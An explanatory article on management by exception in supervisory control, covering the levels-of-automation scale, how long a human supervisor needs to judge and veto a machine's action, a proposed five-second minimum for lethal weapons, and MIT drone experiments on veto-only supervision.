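# Management by exception and the human veto window in supervisory control

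## What is management by exception?

Management by exception divides authority between a machine and its human supervisor. The machine chooses an action, announces it, and carries it out unless the supervisor cancels it within a set time, called the veto window. Designers use this arrangement in airliner cockpits, drone control and air defence, generally when they want one person to oversee more than they could approve step by step.

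A drone simulator from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives a simple example of management by exception. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes a version in which one operator supervises four armed drones with a list of targets to destroy. At the highest automation setting, the computer arms and fires the weapons by itself once a drone is over its target during the permitted period. Up to 30 seconds beforehand, a coloured box appears beside that drone's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing, showing the target, the action and a countdown in seconds. Unless the operator cancels, the computer carries out the action when the countdown reaches zero.

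The computer's rules cover place and time, but not whether the target still belongs on the list, because orders can change during the mission and the operator has to enter the changes. So within those 30 seconds the operator must notice the box, recall or look up the current orders, check the target against them, and cancel if it doesn't match. Meanwhile, the other three drones may need new routes.

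### The supervisor's job

The operator in this example exercises supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and sometimes overrides it, while the machine handles the direct control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. The doors close by themselves, and the lift operator acts only in exceptional cases like this one.

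Supervisory control in the strict sense also requires the computer to close a control loop, meaning it acts on its surroundings, senses the result and adjusts without waiting for the person. Sheridan and Hennessy conclude from this that a complex, partly autonomous system contains more events than its supervisor can follow at once, so the supervisor always works from a selection of them.

Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer, divided the supervisor's job into five roles. For a drone operator, planning means deciding which aircraft should attack which target and when. Teaching (called "instructing" in some versions) means entering those decisions into the computer. Monitoring means watching the flights for errors and making small adjustments, intervening means interrupting the automatic sequence to stop or redirect it, and learning means using the experience to plan better next time. Monitoring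 and adjusting form a fast cycle, interventions lead more slowly to new instructions, and lessons take the longest to affect planning.

Management by exception relies mostly on monitoring, intervening, and a step between them that the list of five leaves out. Sheridan (1984) counted that step separately in another version of the list, in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, as the task of discovering that the machine has failed or finished. Mitchell and colleagues describe intervention as happening when the plan is complete or the computer needs assistance, but a drone about to fire on the wrong target doesn't request assistance. Its red box looks like every other red box, so the supervisor has to find the fault unprompted.

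### Ten levels, and the step from five to six

Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of machine authority in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea robots. Their original table was three pages long. Later writers, including Mitchell and colleagues, usually print a shorter version, paraphrased below.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human makes every decision and takes every action |
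| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the human |

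Level 5 is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception. The two can look almost identical on a screen, with the same proposed action and details, and Mitchell and colleagues left level 5 out of their experiment because it so resembled level 6. If the supervisor doesn't answer, the computer holds back at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. An inattentive supervisor therefore prevents a correct shot at level 5 and allows a wrong one at level 6. At level 7, the computer tells the human about the action only afterwards. Level 6.5, a later addition, has the computer announce the action and perform it at once.

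Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, did much to popularize the terms "consent" and "exception" in this field when he applied them to airliners in 1991. Under management by consent, the automation works towards goals that the pilot has set, but it needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or before certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation can perform every action that the flight requires, and does so unless the pilot objects. Billings's pilot could object at any point in a long flight, so level 6, with the time limit that comes from Sheridan and Verplank, is harsher than the arrangement he had in mind.

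Billings leaned towards consent because it keeps pilots involved and tells them what the aircraft is about to do. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) also link consent to involvement and awareness. But Billings saw that consent protects nobody unless the pilot understands what they are agreeing to, and he thought researchers did not yet know how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

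"Management by exception" was a business term before it was applied to supervisory control. In business, it describes a manager who leaves routine work to subordinates and looks only at results that depart from the plan. Frederick Taylor, the American efficiency engineer, called this the exception principle in 1903. The exception in an office is an unusual case that somebody brings to the manager. In supervisory control, the exception is the supervisor's own objection, and the supervisor has only the machine's announcement to go on, which takes the same form whether the action is right or wrong.

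Writers on weapons and AI more often speak of loops. A person "in the loop" must approve before the machine acts, which corresponds to management by consent. A person "on the loop", as Wilson and colleagues describe the usual meaning, could intervene but need not, which corresponds to management by exception. The terms match only loosely, because "on the loop" can also describe someone who has a stop button but no announcements to respond to, and one typical definition of "in the loop" requires only human input at some level, which almost any system could meet.

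Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. They argue that a robot's control loop returns to its starting point, whereas a decision system gathers information from many places and seldom sends the outcome back to them. Talk of loops then obscures what the person does, and lets a vendor take credit for oversight without describing any. The objection about geometry is weaker for an AI agent that runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, because such an agent does close a loop in Sheridan and Hennessy's strict sense. The objection about vagueness still applies to agents. Wilson and colleagues also ask designers two questions that are more useful than either label: does the machine act unless someone halts it, or does it need a positive instruction?

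### What a level number can and cannot tell

Researchers have used the ten-level scale to predict the effects of automation as well as to answer those two questions. The usual view is that more automation lowers workload and improves routine results, but weakens the operator's awareness and slows recovery when the machine fails.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, reject the forecast for skilled work. They were answering David Kaber, a human-factors researcher who had defended the scales while admitting that results were inconsistent. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues had pooled 18 experiments and reported effects of the level of automation, but only four used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four, added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator,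 and correlated the level of automation with routine performance on the main task. The five correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, were −0.82, 0, 0, 1 and 0. In the nuclear experiment, the operators' awareness rose with automation, contrary to the usual prediction.

There are only five results, and the method scores any difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie, so a zero may mean only that an experiment had too few participants. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method. Still, a designer can't reliably predict from this evidence how a trained crew will perform at level 6. The evidence is thinnest for trained people in complicated settings, and that includes pilots and weapon crews.

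Practitioners also object that real systems do not have a single level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration working group on cockpit automation, which found that several airlines had started with a strict ladder of levels in their policies and then abandoned it. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer separately, in many combinations that cannot be ranked from low to high. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept of levels useful, and no one said yes.

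Mary Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, said in remarks published by the National Academies that a single mission will contain several levels of automation, which vary with the function, the task and the phase of flight. Yet engineering students who hear of a level five, she said, set out to design a level-five system. Her own simulator mixes levels. At its highest setting, arming and firing are at level 6, while the operator still changes routes by hand.

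According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber defends the scales as handy and says designers have nothing better. He also points out that the standards body SAE adopted a set of levels for automated driving. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model with poor predictions is not handy in safety-critical work, and their argument is stronger. But their criticism does not rule out a more modest use of the scale, which is to describe who must act to change the outcome, as when the firing function is called "level 6". Anyone can check that description by inspecting the software, and it holds however well the supervisor performs.

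### What a veto is worth

Two systems at level 6 can give their supervisors very different powers. Most of the difference comes from how long the veto window lasts, what the machine does if the supervisor doesn't respond, and how many windows are open at once.

The veto window nominally runs from the announcement to the last moment the supervisor can cancel, but the supervisor can use only the time left after noticing the announcement. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, put the delay between the onset of a problem and its recognition at seconds to minutes when an operator has lost track of events. A delay of minutes would last longer than a 30-second window.

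A supervisor's silence can mean that they agree, are still thinking, have left the room or have lost the radio link, and a machine that only waits for a cancel command cannot distinguish these cases. Management by exception uses default-to-execute, so the machine acts in all of them, whereas under default-to-hold it would act in none. Mixed designs are also possible, such as one that proceeds on silence only if the supervisor has acknowledged the announcement.

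The number of open windows matters because, as Cummings and Mitchell stress, people solve complex problems one at a time, so simultaneous demands form a queue. Suppose three 30-second windows open together and each action takes 12 seconds to check. Each window would be long enough on its own, but the supervisor would finish the first check at 12 seconds, the second at 24 and the third at 36, six seconds after the weapon had fired.

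Even with enough time, the supervisor needs situation awareness, which researchers commonly divide into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. The drone operator has to see the red box, understand that headquarters has withdrawn that target, and foresee that the drone will hit it anyway when the countdown ends. A lapse at any level makes the veto useless. Awareness suffers when the supervisor has too much to do, because tasks compete for attention. Cummings and Mitchell note that it also suffers when the supervisor has too little to do, through boredom and complacency.

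Complacency here means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. Automation bias is the closely related tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or to disregard such evidence when it turns up. A supervisor can show automation bias on the first day with an unfamiliar system, before it has built up the good record that leads to complacency.

Both management by consent and management by exception can lead to nominal approval. Approval is nominal when the supervisor would have given it even if the action had been wrong, whether by pressing a button or by letting the veto window expire. Billings worried about this in consent systems, where agreement can become perfunctory. Ordinary records rarely reveal nominal approval because they don't show what the supervisor would have done if a correct action had been wrong. For example, a supervisor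 who checks a hundred correct actions and lets them all pass leaves the same log as one who was asleep.

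## How long does a person need to judge an action and cancel it?

Most measurements of how quickly people take over from a machine come from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle. When such a car sounds an alarm, drivers start to brake or steer after two or three seconds on average, but they need about 7 to 20 seconds to take in the traffic around them. A supervisor with a three-second veto window might therefore press cancel without knowing whether cancelling was right.

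### The steps inside the window

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) divide a driver's response into perceiving the signal, processing it, choosing what to do, moving hands and feet into position, and acting. A supervisor with a veto must similarly notice the alert, turn to the case, understand it, decide, and press cancel. The command then has to reach the machine before it acts.

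The equipment adds delays of its own. The announcement takes time to appear on the screen, and the cancel command takes time to travel to the machine. If the window starts when the computer issues the announcement, both delays come out of the supervisor's share:

*usable time = veto window − display delay − command delay*

If there is a one-second delay each way, a person has 8 seconds of a 10-second window to judge the action and cancel it, but only 3 seconds of a 5-second window. The delay is the same in both cases, so it takes up a larger share of the shorter window.

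The information the supervisor needs can arrive even later. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking*, US ground troops' digital maps took 10 to 15 seconds to update the troops' own positions in the 2003 Iraq war. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, put the typical lag of systems that track friendly forces at several minutes. A supervisor who suspected that a target was friendly and waited for the map to update would have run out of time under any window discussed below.

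### An illustrative calculation

People differ in speed, and the same person takes longer over some cases than others, so no single number describes the time a supervisor needs. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Suppose that the time needed, from the announcement appearing on the screen to the press of the button, has a lognormal distribution. Its logarithm then follows the normal bell curve, and the times themselves bunch together at the short end, with a long tail of slow ones. Let the median be 6 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.6. The chance of finishing within *t* seconds is

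*P(t) = Φ( ln(t / 6) / 0.6 )*

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. For 10 seconds, ln(10/6) is 0.51, dividing by 0.6 gives 0.85, and 80% of a standard normal distribution lies below 0.85. The last column of the table takes off one second for the display and one for the command.

| Veto window | Supervisors who finish in time, no delays | With 2 seconds of delays |
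|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 12% | under 1% |
| 5 seconds | 38% | 12% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 68% |
| 20 seconds | 98% | 97% |

Averages are a bad guide to how long the window should be. In this example, slow cases pull the mean above the median, to 7.2 seconds, but a window of that length would still cut off 38% of supervisors before they finished. The window would have to be 16 seconds long for 95% to finish, and 24 seconds for 99%. The slow cases probably also matter most, since a supervisor is likely to take longer when the evidence is confusing or conflicts with what the machine has announced.

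The assumed spread is close to what driving researchers see. Zhang and colleagues describe human response times as skewed towards slow responses. In the 14 studies that gave both a mean and a median, the mean was about 12% higher. A lognormal distribution with that ratio has a log standard deviation of about 0.48. Using 0.48 in the example changes the 5-second result from 38% to 35% and the 10-second result from 80% to 86%.

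The median time makes a much bigger difference, and a designer would have to measure it for the specific task. A 5-second window would be long enough for 80% of supervisors if the median were 3 seconds but for only 7% if it were 12 seconds, and those who finish in time can still reach the wrong answer.

### How fast drivers take over

Takeover time is the interval between the car's request for the driver to take over and the driver's first braking or steering. The time budget, the driver's counterpart to the veto window, is the interval between the request and the point at which the automation reaches its limit, such as a crashed car blocking the lane.

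Zhang and colleagues gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint's (2025) review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. But the averages varied widely between experiments. Drivers who only had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while drivers with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds.

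Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking at another task. Age had no consistent effect. A veto request shown only as a silent coloured box on a control screen is therefore the slower kind of alert, and a supervisor who hasn't needed to cancel anything for months lacks the recent practice that sped up the drivers.

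Takeover time also depends on how much time the designer allows. Zhang and colleagues summarize an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds when drivers were allowed 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, by Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, describes a US government-funded test-track study that found a larger difference. Drivers responded to an urgent alert in 2.1 to 2.3 seconds, but took 17 seconds when the warnings came in stages with a countdown.

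A quick response under a short deadline isn't evidence that the deadline was long enough, because people hurry when they have to and their driving suffers. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies in which drivers given more time took over more slowly but better. The reviewers thought that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver. Another team, which reviewed 17 studies, considered 10 seconds adequate, depending on the driver and the situation. EE World, a trade publication, reports that Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent, and that the two researchers warned against designing routine handovers from data on emergencies.

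Many of these figures are averages of averages, so they don't show how slow some individuals were. Martens and Zhang (2020), summarizing the meta-analysis in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the means suggest. They write, "Collisions are outliers", and add that their analysis covered how quickly people took over, not how well.

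Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time budget suits everyone, and propose that the car predict how long the driver needs in each situation and add a buffer. The studies they tabulate recommend budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. From these, they calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so a driver's first movement takes, on average, less than a third of the recommended time.

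They also think a time budget can be too long. Extra time stops helping at some point, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The same could happen with a veto window if the announcement came before anything on the screen looked wrong.

### Acting is quicker than understanding

A driver who touches the brake has reacted but may not yet understand the situation. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath measured reaction and understanding separately. They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a motorway simulator and distracted some of them with newspaper articles or a game of Tetris on a tablet. After the request to take over, 90% of the highly distracted drivers had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet in place within 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8. They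 took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and the speedometer, so many had taken control before checking their speed or what was behind them.

Even undistracted drivers who only had to monitor the automation reacted later than drivers who had been driving all along. The monitoring drivers were the experiment's closest match to an attentive supervisor. But Kuehn and colleagues had told all the drivers that the car would detect every situation it couldn't handle, and it did, so nobody had to judge whether the automation was wrong.

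In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested only what people had taken in from a traffic scene, without having them drive. They showed 34 participants animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked each as faster than, slower than or level with their own. They judged the number of cars no more accurately after 20 seconds than after 7, and placed them no more accurately after 20 seconds than after 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues attribute this to people having to find the cars before they can watch how each one moves.

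A supervisor can see at a glance that an aircraft is on the screen, but often needs to know something that takes longer to see, such as whether it has begun to turn away. That requires watching the aircraft for a while or relying on the machine's own estimate.

Participants were also poor judges of whether they had enough time. Those who felt rushed didn't score reliably worse than those who felt comfortable. A designer who asks operators whether a window is long enough may therefore learn little about how well they perform in it.

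These times could be longer or shorter than a real veto would take. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested perception, the lowest level of situation awareness. Participants did not have to work out which cars were dangerous or decide anything, which would have taken longer. But they had to memorize four or six cars at once, whereas a supervisor might need only one fact about one target.

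Other researchers have found similar figures using different methods. In 2020, Lu, Happee and de Winter put the time that visually distracted drivers need to regain awareness at about 7 seconds. In a simulator study they cite, drivers needed at least 8 seconds' notice to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as drivers who had been in control throughout. Schwarz and colleagues had 20 drivers answer trivia questions while the car drove itself, and found that drivers took 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving after physically taking over.

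A driver can take the wheel, slow down, and use those seconds to work out the situation while driving, but a supervisor has to work it out before pressing cancel, because pressing cancel is the entire action. The 2.72-second average is therefore a poor guide to how long a veto window should be, and the awareness results are a better one.

A supervisor could imitate the driver by cancelling at once and investigating afterwards. This is reasonable when the machine can easily try a cancelled action again, as an AI agent usually can with a command it hasn't yet run. But each hasty cancellation risks being a false veto if the chance to act passes, as it may with an incoming aircraft.

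### Time margins in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators expect the operator of a plant to show that its staff have enough time to act. If a fire damages the cables that control a pump or valve, the plant's safety plan may depend on someone going to the equipment and working it by hand. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (Kolaczkowski, 2007) gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on when a plant may count on such an action. The time available must exceed the time that staff have shown they need, by a margin that covers what the demonstration left out, such as smoke or a slower crew. The Commission had earlier proposed acceptance criteria of this kind as a formal rule, which NRC (2005) described as realistically conservative.

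The accounting resembles the one for a veto window. As Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* sets it out, analysts start with the time between the reactor's shutdown and the outcome they want to prevent. They subtract the time that passes before the crew receives a cue, which leaves the time available. The time required is the time to diagnose the problem and settle on a response, plus the time to carry it out. The difference between the two is the margin:

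*margin = (total window − delay before the cue) − (diagnosis time + execution time)*

Plants calculate such delays in detail. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, has an appendix that estimates how long smoke detectors take to respond, because the crew can't act on a fire before it is detected.

In the illustrative example, a 10-second window with 2 seconds of delays leaves 8 seconds for a person who typically needs 6. Even with this 2-second margin, 32% of supervisors would fail to finish. The margin has to be large enough to cover slow responses, so setting it requires measuring how much the time needed varies.

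The nuclear numbers don't apply to weapons. Plant crews usually have minutes, and they follow a known procedure for a known event, whereas a weapon's supervisor has to discover whether there is anything to respond to. The method applies better. A plant can't count a crew's action as protection unless the crew shows it can finish in time, and otherwise it has to find another safeguard. By the same standard, a weapon designer couldn't count a veto as a safety feature until trained operators had shown, on realistic cases with realistic delays, that they could use it in time.

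### The five-second proposal

In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack that follows. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik asks Congress to make this the default for attacks on people or on platforms, such as ships and aircraft, when time is not critical. Commanders could waive the minimum for operational need, and the armed services could demand longer windows where civilians are nearby or targets are hard to tell apart.

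Some defensive systems would be exempt. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles, destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds, and other systems shoot down artillery and mortar rounds within seconds of detecting them. These systems must intercept the projectile before it hits, and they target munitions rather than people. Viteznik concedes that an enemy without such a rule would gain some advantage in speed, but she thinks five seconds is a small enough disadvantage to accept.

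ARI bases its five-second figure on three others. From research on drivers, it takes 3 seconds as the least time people need to build even minimal awareness, and 7 seconds as the point after which extra time brings diminishing returns. From research on combat identification, it takes 10 seconds as the point beyond which waiting has real drawbacks. Five seconds is midway between 3 and 7 and well below 10. ARI also cites the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 with less than ten seconds to act, though it accepts that a five-second rule might not have saved the aircraft.

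The driving figures look like those of Lu and colleagues, though ARI doesn't name its studies. In a pilot study for their experiment, seven people watched traffic clips and pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. The minimum was 3 seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough. In the main experiment, people stopped getting better at counting cars at 7 seconds but kept improving at placing them and judging their speeds. At 5 seconds, people are therefore still working out what is in front of them. ARI similarly describes 5 seconds as the middle of a band where "minimal judgment and awareness become possible".

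If the 10-second figure comes from the experiment it most resembles, it doesn't support an upper limit. Bryant and Smith had 24 volunteers shoot at enemy soldiers in a simulation while consulting a map that marked friendly ones. In two of the four rounds, the map was 10 seconds out of date. Participants hit about as many enemies as before but shot significantly more friends, even when they knew about the lag. They could fire whenever they liked, so the experiment measured the harm done by old information, not the effect of waiting. Bryant and Smith call the choice of 10 seconds "somewhat arbitrary".

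If a weapon system stopped updating its data when it made a recommendation, a longer wait would mean firing on older data. That could justify a short veto window, but a designer can avoid the problem by keeping the display live and having the machine withdraw the recommendation if the evidence changes.

#### From driving to targets

ARI calls driving a close civilian counterpart and says that research on weapons is limited. Some differences would make weapon crews faster than the drivers in these studies. The crews are trained, they are already supposed to be watching the screen, and a button is easier to operate than a car.

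A weapon operator has a harder judgement to make than a driver. Drivers can see the road, have years of practice at reading it, and know that the alarm means they should take over. A weapon operator sees symbols produced by a computer, perhaps from the same faulty data that led it to choose the wrong target. Checking them may mean asking another unit or looking up a flight plan, which can take far longer than five seconds. Other cases waiting for attention would add to the delay. The figure of 7 to 12 seconds is therefore better read as the time a person needs to get oriented than as the time needed to verify a target.

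The driving figures are also a poor guide for AI agents. When an agent announces that it will run a script, the supervisor has to read the script and work out what it would delete or send, which takes longer the longer and more complex the script is. But agents seldom face a deadline as strict as the one an incoming missile imposes, so a designer who gives supervisors only five seconds to cancel an action could usually give them more.

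#### From minimum to norm

Commanders might not extend the window beyond five seconds, although ARI insists that this is only a minimum and that they can. Speed makes these weapons attractive, as ARI itself says, so a contractor who meets the legal minimum has little reason to offer a longer window that makes the product slower than a competitor's. Driving research gives a mild example of how a number can become standard. Liang and colleagues report that 7 seconds became a common time budget in experiments on distracted drivers, although a 2013 study that used it had found that drivers' awareness was low. That was only a convention among researchers, and there is no direct evidence of how a legal minimum would affect weapon design.

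The exemptions strengthen the worry, because the rule would cover decisions that are not time-critical, and a crew could usually take thirty seconds or several minutes over those. When time is short, a commander could waive the five seconds. The rule would do the most good against a system that allowed no time at all when there was no need to hurry, and even an arbitrary minimum would be an improvement there.

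Its effect would also depend on what the weapon does if the operator says nothing, which the proposal leaves open. In Viteznik's opening scene, a naval officer authorizes a strike, which is management by consent. There, a five-second minimum stops the officer from approving too fast, and she can take longer. Under management by exception, five seconds could be all the time she gets, and in the illustrative example 62% of supervisors would still be working on the case when the weapon fired.

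#### The law at present

US policy on weapons sets no minimum time. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. ARI objects that an operator who merely scanned a recommendation could meet this requirement, because the phrase doesn't specify what counts as judgment. ARI also wants Congress to write the minimum into law because the directive is a department's internal policy.

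Under UN Regulation No. 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems, a car that has asked its driver to take over must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself safely to a stop. This time limit is easier to accept than a veto window of the same length, because the car stops if the driver does nothing.

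## What did experiments with veto-only supervision find?

Operators in the MIT drone simulator had up to 30 seconds to cancel an attack, at least twice as long as the 5 to 15 seconds that driving researchers recommend for a takeover. Some of them still let drones destroy targets that headquarters had withdrawn. Operators who fired every weapon by hand destroyed even more withdrawn targets, so the experiment doesn't show that the veto arrangement caused the errors. Other drone experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people supervise better when they can veto an action or when they must approve it. Most of the evidence against short veto windows is indirect.

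### Twelve operators, four drones

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell tested ten men and two women aged 20 to 42. According to the fuller laboratory report by Mitchell and colleagues, nine were air force officers or officers in training, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated a military drone. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person ran two 30-minute missions with four drones and 19 targets to destroy. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation, so only three used the veto.

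| Group | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired | Withdrawn targets destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (level 1) | A table of targets and times | Operator | Most |
| Passive (level 2) | A coloured timeline for each drone | Operator | Fewest, tied with active |
| Active (level 4) | The timeline, warnings of busy periods, and suggestions for postponing attacks | Operator | Fewest, tied with passive |
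| Super-active (level 6) | The timeline, and a veto box before each arming and firing | Computer, unless the operator cancelled | Fewer than manual, more than the other two |

The missions ran about four times faster than real ones, to fit a strike of several hours into half an hour. The researchers sped up only the drones, so a 30-second countdown still gave the operator 30 seconds, but new problems arrived about four times as often as they would in a real strike.

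One mission contained 7 unexpected events, such as a new threat on the map or a drone that had to return to base. The other contained 13, some in clusters of two or three within a minute. Operators nominally had two chances to destroy a withdrawn target in the quieter mission and three in the busier one, but the actual number depended on whether they had sent a drone there. Headquarters announced each withdrawal in a red chat message with a sound, usually shortly before the attack was due, so an operator who read the message late had less than the full 30 seconds.

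Operators in the veto group could stop an attack by canceling the arming, canceling the firing, or deleting the target from the drone's route beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues report that the group correctly called off 13 attacks. Operators used a veto box for only five of these and deleted the target for the other eight, even though deleting took more steps. The researchers read this as a sign that the operators understood the situation and weren't just clicking on boxes. The experiment therefore didn't test a veto alone, because most of the successful interventions used the ordinary planning controls.

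### Who hit the wrong targets

The 12 operators together destroyed one withdrawn target in the quieter mission and seven in the busier one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034). Some of the difference comes from the extra opportunities in the busier mission, but the rate also rose, from about 4% (1 of a nominal 24) to 19% (7 of a nominal 36).

The comparison between groups is much weaker. Cummings and Mitchell report that the veto group destroyed more withdrawn targets than the passive and active groups, but the difference between the four levels was not significant. Mitchell and colleagues give a p-value of 0.878, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 88% of the time. The manual group destroyed the most, and the four groups together destroyed seven in the busier mission, so the veto group destroyed at most three in that mission. With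 counts this small, one operator's poor performance could have changed the ranking.

The experiment was far too small to settle the matter. By a standard calculation, a researcher needs about 200 independent opportunities for error in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%. Each group here had nominally 15 across both missions, and these came from only three people. The result is therefore compatible both with the veto doubling the number of wrong attacks and with it making no difference.

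The veto group probably caught most of the wrong attacks. It stopped 13 and let through at most four, even if it was also responsible for the single error in the quieter mission. It would therefore have caught at least three-quarters of them, with operators who had at most two hours' training. That rate might be acceptable for a scheduling system, but it would be alarming for weapons.

Cummings and Mitchell attribute the veto group's errors to complacency and automation bias. The manual group had no automatic firing to rely on, so its errors need a different explanation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that manual operators coped with their heavy workload by scanning the screens in a fixed routine, which became so automatic that they fired on withdrawn targets out of habit. They also mention that the withdrawals arrived late, which could have caused errors in both groups. There were too few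 errors to distinguish between these explanations.

### Awareness and performance scores

The veto group scored highest on understanding what was currently happening. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to the free time that automatic firing gave the group. The group was no better than the others at predicting what would happen next. The difference in understanding across the four groups was marginal (p = 0.084), and there is a problem with how the researchers measured it.

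The article describes its awareness measure as the accuracy of operators' answers to questions sent through the chat window. But Mitchell and colleagues say they dropped that measure because it didn't agree with a second one, a set of ratings based on how each mission went. The p-values in the two documents are identical, so the article's awareness results almost certainly come from the ratings too.

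The veto group's high score for understanding current events is poor evidence that people with a veto know more about what is going on. The score depended on how often an operator left a drone under fire in a threat area and how long drones sat idle at targets because the operator had lost track of them. In the other three groups, a drone sat idle whenever its operator forgot to fire. In the veto group, the computer fired on time, so much of this idling disappeared whether or not anyone was watching.

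However, Mitchell and colleagues report that the veto group answered the chat questions about as slowly as the manual group, and more slowly than the passive and active groups. They suggest that operators who no longer carried out the attacks themselves had to work harder to keep up with events.

The overall performance score has a similar weakness. Operators gained points for destroying the right targets and for checking the damage afterwards, and lost points for mistakes. They lost 45 points for destroying a withdrawn target, the same number they gained for an average legitimate one. An operator who destroyed one extra target of each kind therefore ended with the same score, and few commanders would accept that exchange if the withdrawn target was a friendly unit.

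The two accounts of the experiment also present the performance result differently. The laboratory report's summary says that management by exception performed best on several measures, but with more "catastrophic events" in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. The article stresses that in the busier mission the manual, passive and veto groups were statistically indistinguishable, and that only the active group did worse. Both descriptions fit the data, because the veto group had the best score but was significantly better only than the active group (p = 0.032). The summary calls the destroyed targets "friendly", but the operators knew only that headquarters had taken them off the list.

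The papers' recommendations agree more than their summaries do. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may not be feasible where a wrong action would have severe consequences, as in releasing weapons, and may suit reconnaissance better. Mitchell and colleagues favour the passive timeline, which left all the firing to the operator, as the only display without a major drawback. In a later review, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) cite the experiment as evidence that management by exception can improve performance, though they call it dangerous for military command. That improvement is significant only when compared with the active group.

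### Consent compared with exception

The MIT experiment had no group that approved attacks one at a time, so it can't show whether consent is safer than a veto. Heath Ruff and colleagues made that comparison in 2002. In their experiment, one person supervised up to four simulated drones searching for targets, under manual control, management by consent or management by exception. The researchers also varied how accurate the computer's advice was. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) write in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that performance was clearly better under consent than under either of the other two. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, consent also produced the best ratings for situation awareness and the most trust.

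Ruff's group ran a follow-up in 2004, and Cummings has given two incompatible accounts of its results. In her article with Mitchell, she wrote that the advantage of consent found in the 2002 study did not reappear in the follow-up. In the 2007 review, also co-written with Mitchell, she wrote that both studies found consent superior. The article is more specific because it reports the two studies separately. It is safest to treat the advantage as a single result from 2002 that nobody has clearly repeated.

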